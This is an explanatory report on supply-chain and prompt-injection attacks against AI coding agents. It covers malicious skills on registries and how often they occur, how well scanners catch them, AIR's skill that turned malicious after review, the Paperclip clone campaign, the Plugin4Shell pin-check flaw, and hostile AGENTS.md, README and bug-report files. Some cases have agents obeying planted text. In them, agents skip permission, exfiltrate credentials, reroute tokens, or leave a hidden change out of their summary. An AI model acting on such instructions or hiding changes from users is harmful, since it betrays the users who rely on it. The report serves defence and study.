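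Checking skills before publication would have stopped most of the original campaign. OpenSourceMalware found its first malicious skill within minutes, and many of the harmful commands were in plain text in the first paragraph of SKILL.md. Hundreds of the skills were also near-copies, so a registry that detected one could have blocked the rest. Such checks delay honest publishers and sometimes flag harmless skills, but that seems much better than letting anyone distribute malware.

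Stricter account rules would have made publishing hundreds of skills slower, but they would not have kept out every attacker. Some malicious skills came from older accounts that Bitdefender believes attackers had taken over, including an account from 2016 that had also published clean skills.

Running the agent in a sandbox would have limited the damage from skills that attacked through their own code, but it would not have protected someone who pasted the command into Terminal, outside the sandbox. Pinning skills to a fixed version would not have helped much, since most of these skills were malicious from their first version.

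Users could have protected themselves by refusing to install any extra program that a skill asked for, although some legitimate skills need one. Keeping cryptocurrency wallets and important passwords on a different computer from the agent is less convenient, but it protects them even if the user installs the malicious program.

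## A study of 98,380 skills: how common malicious ones are

The high shares of malicious skills on ClawHub were measured on one registry during an attack. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, found a much lower rate in two other registries. Of the 98,380 skills they collected in January 2026, they confirmed that 157 were malicious, which is about 0.16%, or one in 630.

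### How the researchers found them

The skills came from skillsmp.com (73,193) and skills.rest (25,187). Both sites build their listings by crawling public code on GitHub, and neither reviewed the skills it listed. The study did not cover ClawHub, private collections or the official skills that AI companies publish.

The researchers first screened the skills for 14 suspicious patterns, such as collecting passwords, sending data to an outside server or hiding instructions in a comment. Software searched the scripts for these patterns. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read the SKILL.md files, because an author can word a malicious instruction in too many ways for a simple search to find. Of the skills screened, 4,287 (4.4%) matched at least one pattern.

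They then ran each suspicious skill in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and recorded the skill's network traffic, file access and commands. Each skill ran several times with different inputs, for up to 60 seconds. 762 skills went to human review for behavior such as sending a fake key to an outside server or contacting a server that their documentation didn't mention.

Two researchers separately read the logs and the code and compared each skill's behaviour with its description. They counted a skill as malicious only if both agreed. Most of the 605 skills they did not count as malicious were legitimate tools that looked suspicious for good reason, such as password managers and programs for testing a company's defences.

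### What the malicious skills did

Liu and colleagues counted 632 "vulnerabilities" in the 157 skills, an average of 4.03 each. They used the word for each separate instance of a harmful technique, though it normally means an accidental weakness.

The most common technique was remote script execution (159 instances), in which a skill downloads code and runs it. Behaviour manipulation (119) uses text to steer the agent's decisions, for example by discouraging it from asking permission. Credential harvesting (112) collects passwords and keys. About 84% of instances were in SKILL.md rather than in scripts, so a scanner that reads only code would miss most of them.

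The researchers found features in 115 of the malicious skills (73.2%) that users could not have inferred from the documentation. The most common was contact with an undisclosed server. One email skill told the agent to send the attacker a hidden copy of every message without asking or telling the user. A presentation skill copied a legitimate one almost exactly but added three lines that made the agent upload the user's files. Another skill routed everything the user sent to Claude through the attacker's server.

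One publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 malicious skills. Each impersonated a different brand, and all 85 shared 26 identical lines of text. Without that publisher, 72 malicious skills remain, the rate falls to about 0.07%, and the average number of techniques per skill falls to 3.6. Many of the study's percentages therefore reflect this one campaign as much as malicious skills in general.

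### Is 0.16% a lower bound?

Liu and colleagues treat their count of 157 malicious skills as a minimum, because the study could miss some at every stage. The 94,093 skills that matched no pattern were never run, and if one in a thousand of those was malicious, the total would rise by 94. A skill could also run harmlessly during a one-minute test and do harm later.

To estimate how many malicious skills they had missed, the researchers read 413 of the 4,130 suspected skills they had not confirmed. They judged that 1.9% were attacks the test had failed to catch. That suggests about 78 more malicious skills and an overall rate of 0.24%.

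A further 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that did not go off during the test. The paper's appendix calls these skills "dormant malware". If that description is right, the collection held about 3,850 more malicious skills and the true rate was just over 4%. That is hard to believe. Most of the unconfirmed skills that did act suspiciously turned out to be harmless tools, and it would be odd if those that did nothing suspicious were more likely to be malicious. Many of the skills whose triggers did not go off may contain ordinary code that runs only under certain conditions.

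Wang and colleagues provide better evidence of missed cases. They ran the study's published software on 100 malicious skills from ClawHub, and it detected nine. Many skills on ClawHub contained instructions for users to install the malware themselves, so running the skill in a container may have revealed nothing.

The original count may also be too high. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) reviewed the same 157 skills in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* and confirmed only 95 as malicious. They classed 34 as benign and the other 28 as risky despite a legitimate purpose or too ambiguous to judge. With 95 cases, the rate would be just under 0.1%. Liu and colleagues point out that the registries removed all 157 skills after receiving their report. This is weak confirmation, because a registry has little reason to keep a skill that security researchers have called malicious.

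The 0.16% rate is a lower bound only if the original reviewers judged intent correctly. I think giving one exact rate would be misleading, but a few malicious skills per thousand seems plausible for these registries.

### Why ClawHub's share was so much higher

The study's snapshot dates from January and leaves out ClawHub, where the main wave of malicious uploads began on January 31. The percentage of malicious skills also depends on the size of the registry. The 341 that Koi found made up 12% of ClawHub on February 1, but the same number would have been about 0.35% of the 98,380 skills in this study.

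Wang and colleagues allow a fairer comparison because they used one detector on seven registries. By about March 2026 they had collected 150,108 different skills. Their detector flagged 620, and they confirmed 400 of those by hand, or 0.27% of all the skills collected.

| Registry | Skills collected | Confirmed malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 37,858 | 230 | 0.61% |
| Skills.rest | 9,643 | 58 | 0.60% |
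| SkillsMP | 11,064 | 35 | 0.32% |
| Smithery | 10,598 | 20 | 0.19% |
| SkillsLLM | 30,734 | 25 | 0.08% |
| Skills Directory | 34,092 | 25 | 0.07% |
| Skills.sh | 30,789 | 7 | 0.02% |

These shares are slightly too low, because the registry counts include duplicates. ClawHub still had the highest share, by a small margin. The figure for Skills.rest is about seven times the 0.08% that Liu and colleagues found there in January, which shows how much the result depends on the date and the method.

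### Malicious, vulnerable and careless skills

Some published figures are far higher because they count security problems of every kind. An earlier study of 31,132 skills found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them, without separating attacks from mistakes. Later papers sometimes don't make this distinction clear. Guo and colleagues cite Snyk for 76 confirmed malicious payloads among 3,984 skills on ClawHub, while Wang and colleagues cite Snyk for 1,467. The larger number probably includes skills with any security flaw.

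A malicious skill is designed to harm its users. A vulnerable skill has an honest author but contains a weakness that an attacker can exploit. A careless skill exposes passwords or keys during normal use because its author handled them badly. The last two categories overlap, and many researchers call both "vulnerable".

Chen, Zhang and colleagues, including several of the researchers behind the 98,380-skill study, examined this carelessness in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (April 2026). They drew a random sample of 17,022 from the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP on February 12 and searched it for skills that handled credentials in a risky way. They then ran 3,156 candidates with Claude Code, using traceable fake credentials. Each candidate ran three times with an ordinary request and three times with outside material containing an instruction to reveal a key.

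They found that 520 skills (3.1%) exposed credentials. Of these, 83 were malicious and 437 exposed credentials because their authors had made a mistake. Of the skills with mistakes, 237 leaked consistently only when the researchers attacked them, so they were vulnerable in the narrower sense. The other 200 leaked in normal use.

Debug logging caused 1,007 of the 1,371 problems in the 437 skills. Programmers often make a script print its internal values while testing it, then forget to remove the line. In an ordinary program, the output may appear only on the programmer's own screen. An agent passes it to the language model, so a printed password becomes part of the conversation, and an attacker can use prompt injection to request it. One Google Workspace skill, apparently unrelated to the malicious skill of the same name, printed the user's OAuth access token and refresh token.

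Another 107 skills contained credentials that developers had written directly into the files, where anyone who downloaded the skill could read them. In 72% of these cases, the project's history showed signs of AI-assisted programming. Chen and colleagues suspect that coding assistants are spreading this practice, but they don't report the same percentage for skills without leaks, so the figure may only reflect how many skill developers use AI.

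After the researchers reported the problems, developers fixed 91.6% of the cases with hardcoded credentials, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 independent copies of the projects. The owners therefore also have to revoke the exposed keys, as after the Vercel breach.

The 83 malicious skills make up 0.49% of the sample, compared with 0.19% for SkillsMP in the January study. Part of the increase may come from ClawHub, since SkillsMP lists whatever it finds on GitHub and at least one of the malicious skills came from a GitHub collection of OpenClaw skills. Copying also spread the malware. The researchers traced one malicious program to 330 files in 70 projects, under 15 skill names.

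### How well scanners detect malicious skills

A scanner's detection rate is the share of malicious skills it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless skills it flags. Both depend heavily on the skills in the test.

Wang and colleagues tested their own detector, MALSKILLS, on 200 real skills from ClawHub. Guo and colleagues tested other people's scanners on MalSkillBench, a much larger set in which most of the malicious skills are artificial but verified to work. In *SkillsMetric*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) built a fast scanner that uses no language model and tested it mostly on real skills into which they had inserted attacks. *SKILLLITE* presents a detector that uses a small language model on the user's own computer, and tests it on three sets, including the 157 skills from the January study.

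| Detector | Malicious skills in test | Harmless skills in test | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MALSKILLS | 100 | 100 | 92% | 5% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, on MalSkillBench | 3,944 | 4,000 | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard, on MalSkillBench | 3,944 | 4,000 | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| VirusTotal, on MalSkillBench | 3,944 | 4,000 | 21.6% | 0.1% |
| SkillsMetric | 266 | 2,000 | 62.4% | About 5% |
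| SKILLLITE, on MalSkillBench | 3,944 | 4,000 | 86.9% | 5.1% |
| SKILLLITE, on SkillTrustBench | 2,863 | 1,643 | 96.1% | 5.0% |
| SKILLLITE, on the January study's skills | 157 | 299 | 73.7% | 4.8% |

SkillsMetric's false-alarm rate can be calculated from its published precision, the share of its alarms that were correct. The abstract of the MalSkillBench paper gives 98.4% as Sentry's detection rate for code attacks alone, but the detailed results give that figure for all malicious skills. They list 97.6% for attacks through text. But Sentry also flagged 937 of the 4,000 harmless skills.

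The developers of MALSKILLS, SkillsMetric and SKILLLITE measured their own tools, which usually favours the tool. One SKILLLITE author also worked on MalSkillBench, and another worked on the January study. SKILLLITE's lower detection rate on the 157 skills may be partly due to problems with the labels, because Yang and colleagues judged many of those skills not to be malicious.

VirusTotal's detection rate depends heavily on which skills it is tested on. It detected 87.9% of the real malicious skills in MalSkillBench but only 21.6% of the whole set. Most of the real ones delivered known malware, which antivirus engines are good at recognising.

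Results for Cisco's scanner vary even more. With a language model, it found 96% of the malicious skills in the test by Wang and colleagues and wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless ones. In *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), which used only 140 skills, a version with a smaller model found 85% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 67% of the harmless ones. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) ran the scanner without a model on skills from sources held out for testing, and it found 2.5% of the malicious ones. No detector in that test combined a high detection rate with few false alarms.

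The language model a scanner uses can matter as much as the scanner. When Wang and colleagues tried five models in MALSKILLS, the detection rate ranged from 70% to 95% and the false-alarm rate from 5% to 24%. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, the best detector was skill-vetter, itself a skill, which missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. But with the small model used in the SKILLLITE tests, skill-vetter flagged 51% of the harmless skills in MalSkillBench.

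False alarms are common because harmless skills often do the same things as malicious ones. A skill that publishes a website needs a password for the server, and many skills have to install other programs. Yang and colleagues found that scanners often flag such actions without checking whether the skill needs them for its stated purpose. They obtained results from NVIDIA's SkillSpector for 84,560 skills on ClawHub, and 45.8% of those results were recommendations not to install the skill.

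Published tests have also found commercial scanners unreliable against a determined author.

### What a small false-alarm rate means when malware is rare

Because almost all skills are harmless, even a 5% false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills and 0.16% of them are malicious, as in the January study. A scanner with the test results of MALSKILLS would flag 92% of the 160 malicious skills, or about 147. It would also flag 5% of the 99,840 harmless ones, or 4,992.

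The registry would then have 5,139 flagged skills, with about 34 false alarms for each malicious one. Reviewing them all at ten minutes each would take more than 850 hours. Blocking them all automatically would remove thousands of skills by honest authors.

In a test with equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills, about 95% of the same scanner's alarms are correct. The difference comes from the base rate, which is the share of scanned skills that are malicious.

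A lower false-alarm rate makes a much larger share of alarms correct. *SkillGate* reports a detection rate of 76.9% and false alarms on 1.13% of 1,500 harmless files. In the same imaginary registry, about one in ten of its alarms would be correct. A scanner with a 92% detection rate would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.15% for half of its alarms to be correct.

Real scans show the same effect, though its size varies. Liu and colleagues estimate that at most 1.1% of the skills Cisco's scanner flagged in their collection were malicious. SkillsMetric flagged 2,414 of 138,133 real skills, and its developers found that the highest-scoring ones were mostly legitimate security tools. That scan covered only the SKILL.md files, so it may have missed malicious scripts. Detectors of hijacked agents can have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*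 (2026) describes one that gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of the cases were attacks.

MALSKILLS did much better in practice than its test result suggested. Of the 620 real skills it flagged, 400 (65%) were malicious. The other 220 were false alarms, about 0.15% of the skills it scanned. The harmless skills in its test were popular, and popular skills may do more and therefore look more suspicious than the average skill. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), reviewers agreed that 131 of 158 flagged skills (83%) were malicious, although this leaves out the cases they disagreed about. Scanners can therefore be useful on a large registry, but developers need to measure false alarms on ordinary skills as well as on a balanced test set.

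### Which controls would have helped

Users trusted skills that the two registries had listed without checking, and installing one typically gave it the agent's own access.

As on ClawHub, a search for near-copies would have been easy and effective, since the 85 brand impersonations were more than half of the confirmed malicious skills. It would probably cause few false alarms if the registry compared skills only with known malware. It would miss the first copy and any skill that an attacker wrote separately.

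For the rest, it makes sense to use scanners to decide which skills a person should check first. The January study worked this way, and fewer than 4% of its 4,287 initial suspects were confirmed as malicious. Running the suspects in a container left 762 for people to review. Container runs take more time and computing power than a quick scan, but a registry could limit the extra work by starting with new and widely downloaded skills.

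Carelessly written skills need different controls. Registries could check each skill for hardcoded passwords before publishing it, which would help authors as well as users. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also recommend that agent software remove recognisable credentials from a script's output before the model sees it. This would protect users even if the author never fixed the skill, though it would miss credentials in an unfamiliar format.

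A clean scan does not prove that a skill is safe. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) makes this point about ClawHub's automatic verdicts. Least privilege therefore still matters for skills that no scanner flags.

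## Skills and plugins that change after they are reviewed

Even an accurate scan covers only what a skill contained when it was scanned. An agent may load the skill weeks later, after the publisher has changed its files or rewritten a web page the skill depends on. In June 2026, the security firm AIR used this gap to get a test skill past several scanners. In July, an attacker published clean copies of popular skills and later added malware to them. The usual defence is to pin a skill or plugin to its reviewed version, but in September AIR disclosed that four major coding agents did not check that they had received the pinned version.

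### AIR's test skill

AIR presented its skill, brand-landingpage, as a way to build a web page for the user's brand with Stitch, a Google design tool. AIR submitted it to a public collection of 156 skills on GitHub, according to The Hacker News (2026). The collection had about 36,000 stars, so the skill looked as popular as the collection once the maintainers accepted it a few days later. AIR then advertised it on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers.

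The skill contained no malware. It told the agent to install Stitch's developer software by following the documentation on a website that AIR controlled. At first the link led to Google's real documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those built into the registry skills.sh, marked the skill as safe. After many people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

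Johannes Hoppe, who writes for the training and consulting firm Agentic.Schule, traced the skill through GitHub's public records. He reports in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (2026) that the file was still available in September and contained no suspicious lines. It told the agent to treat the documentation as "the ground truth", install the software if it was missing, and not bother the user with the details. Hoppe notes that an honest author could have written the same instructions for new software that changes often. Only the web address was wrong, and most readers would not know the right one.

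The GitHub records include the request to add the skill, the review and the file itself. They support AIR's account of how a harmless-looking skill got into a well-known collection. They can't show how many agents followed the link or what AIR's page contained on a particular day. The figure of 26,000 agents, and the claim that some belonged to company accounts, come from AIR alone. AIR was launching its own marketplace for skills, so it benefited from a large number.

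AIR's claim about the scanners is easier to believe. The Hacker News notes that three weeks earlier, the security company Trail of Bits had bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and all three scanners on skills.sh.

AIR counted agents by the email addresses its script sent back. This is better evidence than a download count because the script had to run, but the total could still include repeated runs or researchers' test machines. *Plugin4Shell*, AIR's September report on the pinning flaw, describes the June test as having "seized control of over 26,000 agents". That overstates what AIR did. An agent that ran this script would probably have run a harmful one, but the damage would have depended on what each agent could access, which AIR did not test.

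### Was the test justified?

AIR defends the test by saying that the script was designed to be harmless and that the test showed how little people should rely on stars, scanner results and open-source reputation. A test on AIR's own computers could have shown that the scanners missed the link, but not how many people would install the skill.

Those people thought they were installing a design tool and had not agreed to take part in an experiment. AIR ran code on their computers and collected their email addresses, including some from company accounts. It probably could have learned almost as much by counting visits to its page and running the script only on its own machines, though the count would have been less precise.

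In September, after the test had ended, the skill's public file still linked to AIR's domain, so anyone who used the skill depended on AIR to keep attackers from taking over that domain.

### Clean copies that became malicious

The attack in July used skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* gives a timeline. (Zenity sells security products for AI agents.) On July 2, the attacker copied Paperclip's entire source code, including its skills, into a GitHub organisation with a name similar to the real one. By July 5, skills.sh listed the copied skills, which were still identical to the originals, and one already showed 2,264 installs.

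On July 11, the attacker added the same malicious setup guide in seven places. The guide contained instructions for the agent to download and run a program from the attacker's server. The program searched more than 100 locations for SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets, and sent what it found to the attacker.

The main skill files still described ordinary tasks. An agent opened the setup guide only when it had to install or start Paperclip, so someone who read only SKILL.md would have missed the attack. The guide also called the attacker's copy the only supported version and warned agents not to use the official package.

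The same attacker published two malicious packages on PyPI, the Python registry. Researchers identified one in under two hours and the other within an hour, although downloads continued until July 26. The skills remained on skills.sh for 22 days after they became malicious and appeared on its list of trending skills. Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. The PyPI packages were probably found sooner because many people and automated systems already look for malware there.

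TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports 1.7 million downloads in its headline. This figure is the sum of the install counters for all the skills in the family, and the counters do not measure how many different people installed them.

The skills have similar install counts, which suggests that many users installed them as a set. On July 11, the leading skill showed 7,800 installs, and the six listed skills averaged about the same, with 46,600 in total. Later, several skills each showed nearly 300,000. If six skills account for most of the 1.7 million installs, the total could represent fewer than 300,000 installations of the whole set. The number of people may be lower still, since one person can install the set several times.

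Even after a skill was installed, the malware ran only if the agent opened and followed the setup guide or installed the attacker's copy of Paperclip. Zenity Labs does not know how many people lost credentials.

Taking down the listings did not remove the skills from users' computers. TechRadar notes that users had to delete them by hand. Zenity advises users to replace any credentials the malware could have reached, unless they can rule out that it ran.

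### How pinning and content hashes work

A version label such as "v3" is a weak way to identify a skill, because its publisher can usually attach the same label to different files. A content hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents, is safer because any change to the file gives a different hash. With SHA-256, a common method, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3. There is no known practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash as an existing one.

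Suppose a reviewer approves version 3 of a skill and records its hash. The publisher then adds a malicious line without changing the version number. An installer that checks only the version number accepts the changed skill, but one that compares the hash of the files it received with the recorded hash detects the mismatch and stops.

Plugins for coding agents usually come from Git, a system that stores the history of code. Git gives each saved version, or commit, an identifier called a hash. A plugin marketplace lists where to find each plugin, and it can use the hash to pin an entry to one commit. Without a pin, as Red Hat (2026) points out, users get the publisher's latest code. A single malicious change then reaches everyone who installs the plugin afterwards.

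### Plugin4Shell

AIR found that Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit but didn't check that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the request return different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the fix as one line of code that compares the files with the pin and stops the installation if they don't match.

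The attacker needed to control only the plugin's repository, not the marketplace. According to Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026), the attacker could be a dishonest author, someone who stole the maintainer's account, or a new owner. AIR reports that repository takeovers affected 925 skills already in use and 134,000 agents, but these are also its own figures.

Users did not have to do anything for the attack to work. Trent (2026) explains in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so malicious code could replace a harmless plugin the user had installed long before.

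AIR told all four makers in June. Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the makers' own pages on September 27:

| Agent | Fixed version | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released June 16 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on June 17 |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI listed the new check in its changelog, and AIR verified the fix on August 12 |
| GitHub Copilot | None found | GitHub said the flaw did not affect Copilot |
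| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google said it was retiring the program and would not fix it |

Google directed Gemini CLI users to its newer tool, Antigravity. The attack needed a branch (a named line of development) or tag whose name looks like a commit hash, and GitHub said in its defence that its site does not allow such names. AIR answered that Copilot also accepts plugins from other hosts, such as Bitbucket. Pixel Magazine's *Falha 0-click em agentes de código IA expõe plugins a ataque total* (2026) reports this exchange.

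Both companies may be right. AIR acknowledges that a marketplace could block this form of the attack by accepting only plugins hosted on GitHub, though that would not stop the variant that worked on Gemini CLI. So Copilot users were probably safe if their plugins came from GitHub, but may not have been if they came from other hosts.

The same rule would have protected Claude Code and Codex users whose plugins came from GitHub. AIR claims in its headline that the flaw affected "millions of agents". That many may have been running vulnerable software, but far fewer probably had a plugin that an attacker could replace this way.

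As of September 18, none of the makers had published a security advisory, and the flaw had no CVE number, the standard identifier for tracking known flaws. Claude Code's release notes for the fixed version listed nine changes but did not mention the pin check. Someone who updated only for announced security fixes could have stayed vulnerable for months.

### Which controls would have helped

Users trusted a review, a popular listing or a pinned version, none of which guaranteed what their agent would run. Installing the skill or plugin gave its publisher the same access as the agent, and updates kept that access without new approval from the users.

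Agents should check a plugin's hash whenever they install or update it. This takes almost no time and would have prevented Plugin4Shell. For skills, the hash has to cover every file in the folder, because the malicious Paperclip instructions were outside SKILL.md. Pinning would have protected users who installed those skills before July 11 and stayed on that version, but anyone who first installed them later would have pinned the malware.

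Hash checks would not have stopped AIR's test, because the skill's files did not change. Publishers could avoid this by copying the documentation into the skill, so that reviewers and scanners see the same text as the agent. A registry could require this for setup instructions. Any software those instructions install would also need to be pinned, or an attacker could change the software instead.

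Copied documentation goes out of date, which is a problem for software that changes every week. Some skills also have to read live pages, for example to check prices or search the news. It seems reasonable to let them do this for information but not for instructions on what to install. However, an agent cannot reliably tell the two apart, so it should ask the user before installing anything that a web page recommends.

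Publisher signatures help when someone takes over a repository. Varun Dubey, whose company sells WordPress plugins, describes how they work in *Signed Plugin Updates* (2026). The publisher lists the product, version and hash of each release and signs the list with a private key. The customer's website checks the signature before it installs the update. An attacker who controls the repository but not the key can't produce a valid signature.

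Dubey found that signing took a few releases to introduce and that customers never noticed it. Publishers have to keep the key somewhere safer than the repository, or someone who breaks into the repository may get the key too. Signatures don't show that a publisher is honest. AIR could have signed its test skill, and the Paperclip attacker could have signed the copies with a new key. Signatures would have protected users from those copies only if their software checked for the real Paperclip project's key.

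Reviewing every update would have caught the malicious Paperclip guide if the reviewer had looked beyond the main files. Reviewers usually need to read only what has changed since the last approved version, and seven new copies of a guide that downloads and runs a program should stand out. But if a company uses 50 skills and each changes twice a month, ten-minute reviews would take almost 17 hours a month.

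That burden gives users a reason to pin a skill and never update it, but they then miss security fixes. For example, they would have kept the accidental credential leaks that Chen, Zhang and colleagues found, even after the skills' developers had fixed them. Automatic updates deliver such fixes but can also install malware. For this reason, Docs.rs' *pinner 0.0.8*, the documentation for a tool that pins components of automated build jobs, recommends upgrading as a deliberate step.

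A sensible compromise is to pin third-party skills and plugins, check regularly for security fixes, and review those first. Users should generally install updates to the agent itself promptly, because its maker already has extensive access to their computers and Plugin4Shell showed that pins are only as reliable as the program that checks them.

Companies can reduce the work by keeping reviewed copies in a repository they control and having their agents install from there. An attacker who takes over the original repository then can't change what employees receive. But someone has to maintain the copies, and employees have to wait for new skills. AIR sells a managed marketplace as an alternative, but its customers have to trust AIR's reviews instead.

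Hoppe recommends that people write their own skills. This is practical for a page of instructions on a familiar task, which an agent can help draft, but much less so for a plugin with thousands of lines of code. Even a homemade skill's behavior can change without warning if it tells the agent to follow instructions on someone else's website.

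## Instruction files that tell agents which packages to trust

A skill or plugin affects an agent only after someone installs it. Coding agents also follow instruction files in the folder where the user starts them, and such a file can get there without the user installing anything. In October 2026, the security company Forever Security reported finding one in a customer's Downloads folder. Its instructions led a coding agent to try to install a malicious package, although the file itself contained no malware.

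### Why agents follow files in a project folder

Developers keep a text file in a project's folder that tells coding agents what a new colleague would need to know, such as which tools the project uses and how to run its tests. This file is usually called AGENTS.md, and Codex, Cursor and other agents read it. Claude Code has its own version, CLAUDE.md. Since September 2026, it has read AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md, as Cornelißen reports in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026). Codex reads its instruction files before it does any work, according to OpenAI's documentation, cited in David's *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (2026).

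Instruction files such as AGENTS.md save time only if the agent follows them without asking about each line. Many legitimate ones list packages to install, so an added malicious package does not look unusual. Nothing in the file reliably identifies its author, and any person or program that can write to the folder can change it. An agent should treat a stranger's web page as information and not follow instructions hidden in it (prompt injection). But it is supposed to follow AGENTS.md, so it has less reason to reject a malicious instruction there.

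Agents therefore rely partly on whether the user trusts the folder. Codex follows an AGENTS.md file only in a trusted folder, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there (Markovic, 2026, *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*). Trusting a whole folder makes sense for a project, where the user can read the file once and expect it to stay the same, but much less sense for Downloads, where new files arrive from all over the internet.

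Starting the agent in a subfolder may not help, because Claude Code reads any AGENTS.md in the folder where it starts and in every folder above it, unless a CLAUDE.md is there. If someone unpacks a project inside Downloads and starts Claude Code in the project's folder, it can still load instructions from Downloads. Cornelißen adds that a personal CLAUDE.md in the user's settings folder does not prevent this.

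### The file in the Downloads folder

Forever Security, which sells software that monitors AI agents, reports in *Markdown Is the New Executable* that its software stopped a customer's agent from installing function-color, a package on npm, the JavaScript registry. The package belonged to a malware campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years. Blocking a known malicious package is routine, but the researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, noticed that the instruction to install it had come from a file in the Downloads folder rather than a code project. Nobody knew how the file had got there.

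The file was roughly 2,000 words (13 KB), and most of it looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. Near the end, it presented the installation as preparation for the user's task. Markovic says agents refuse a short request to install the package, so the length probably mattered.

Weizman and Samet showed that one way such a file could arrive is through a web page, which can start a download by itself and choose the file's name and contents. David reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried their demonstration page in several browsers. Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved the file without asking but showed a notification, while Brave asked for approval first. A user might notice the download but would have to know why a text file could be dangerous.

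To test Codex, the researchers put the customer's unchanged file in the Downloads folder of an isolated virtual machine, opened Codex there and gave it a task. Codex added an MCP server to its settings, supposedly to provide project tools, and starting that server installed the package. The settings apply to the whole computer, so every later Codex session would run the attacker's command, even in a different folder and after the user deleted AGENTS.md.

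This worked in more than 90% of attempts, but most attempts used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once. The figure therefore measures how often Codex followed the instructions, not how often the malware did harm.

The researchers tested Claude Code with a CLAUDE.md they had written. Its instructions were to have the agent change a project setting so that requests for Anthropic's model would go through what looked like an internal company gateway but was actually the researchers' server. Each request carried the user's OAuth token, and when the researchers used a captured token with Anthropic's real service, the service accepted them as the user. This attack did not need a malicious package. In the next session, the server could also respond in place of the model and send the agent commands to run.

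Markovic and Cornelißen report that Claude Code changed the settings in about half of the tests, while *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) gives the same figure for running the attacker's code. Both could be true, because an attacker whose server receives the agent's requests can send the agent commands. Running code within the same session worked only about a fifth of the time.

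### How much the tests show

The researchers found Claude Code much harder to fool than Codex, but the comparison is not fair because they used different files to make the two agents do different things. Cornelißen's account doesn't give the number of trials or the model versions, so "more than 90%" could come from 20 attempts or 200, and it is hard to predict how a newer model would do.

It is also unclear how much harm the original file would have done. According to David, the campaign behind function-color delivers malware to Windows computers, but the file started the installation through a part of macOS. If both descriptions are right, the package may have done little on the Macs the file was written for.

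About half of Forever's customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, according to the company's own data. These customers are companies, and one employee may be enough for a company to count, so the share of people who do this is probably much lower. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads* reports that Claude Code alone started more than 1,300 sessions there, but doesn't give the number started elsewhere. Weizman told BleepingComputer that people do it to tidy the folder or work on something they have just downloaded. These are ordinary reasons, so the practice is unlikely to be rare.

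Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commented on the research. Both advise users to start agents in the project's folder.

### Instructions inside real projects

Attackers have several ways to put instructions in users' own projects, which, unlike Downloads, users can't avoid working in. *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md* (Waizman, 2026) describes one of the simplest, adding a line to the AGENTS.md of a public project. Waizman, who works for the security company Backslash, found that Codex followed such an instruction before it started on the user's request. The test used a mode in which Codex runs with nobody present to notice.

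An ordinary package can also write an agent's instruction file. *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, by NVIDIA's security testers, describes a malicious Go library that checked whether it was running inside Codex and, if so, wrote an AGENTS.md file. The new instructions made Codex add a five-minute delay to the user's program and leave the change out of its summary. According to daily.dev, OpenAI concluded that the attack was not significantly riskier than any other compromised dependency.

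OpenAI has a point, because a malicious library already runs code on the machine and could steal files without the agent. But the agent's changes go into the developer's own program, so they could reach its users and would remain after someone removed the library.

Attackers can also target instruction files through bug reports. Vaughan (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench*, summarises a test by Singh, Yang and Chen of Concordia University, who made 696 malicious variants of six bug reports for two real Python projects. Vaughan reports a 79% success rate for attacks that targeted AGENTS.md. An attacker who gets an agent to change that file can also influence later sessions, including those of colleagues who never saw the bug report.

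Agents also act on files meant only as information, so protecting AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md would not be enough. In tests described in Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026), instructions hidden in a project's README led agents to send sensitive data to outside servers in up to 85% of cases. When the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, asked Claude Code and Codex to check a third-party library for security problems, text in the library led them to run a malicious program. The Hacker News (2026) notes that certain configuration files make Claude Code ask whether the user trusts the folder, but a README does not.

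Hackread's *Agentjacking* describes a test by the security company Tenet involving Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. Tenet found 2,388 organisations whose addresses for sending reports to Sentry were publicly visible. It then used fake reports that suggested running Tenet's own test package as the solution, and agents at more than 100 companies ran the code. The agents read the reports as part of their routine work, without opening a suspicious folder.

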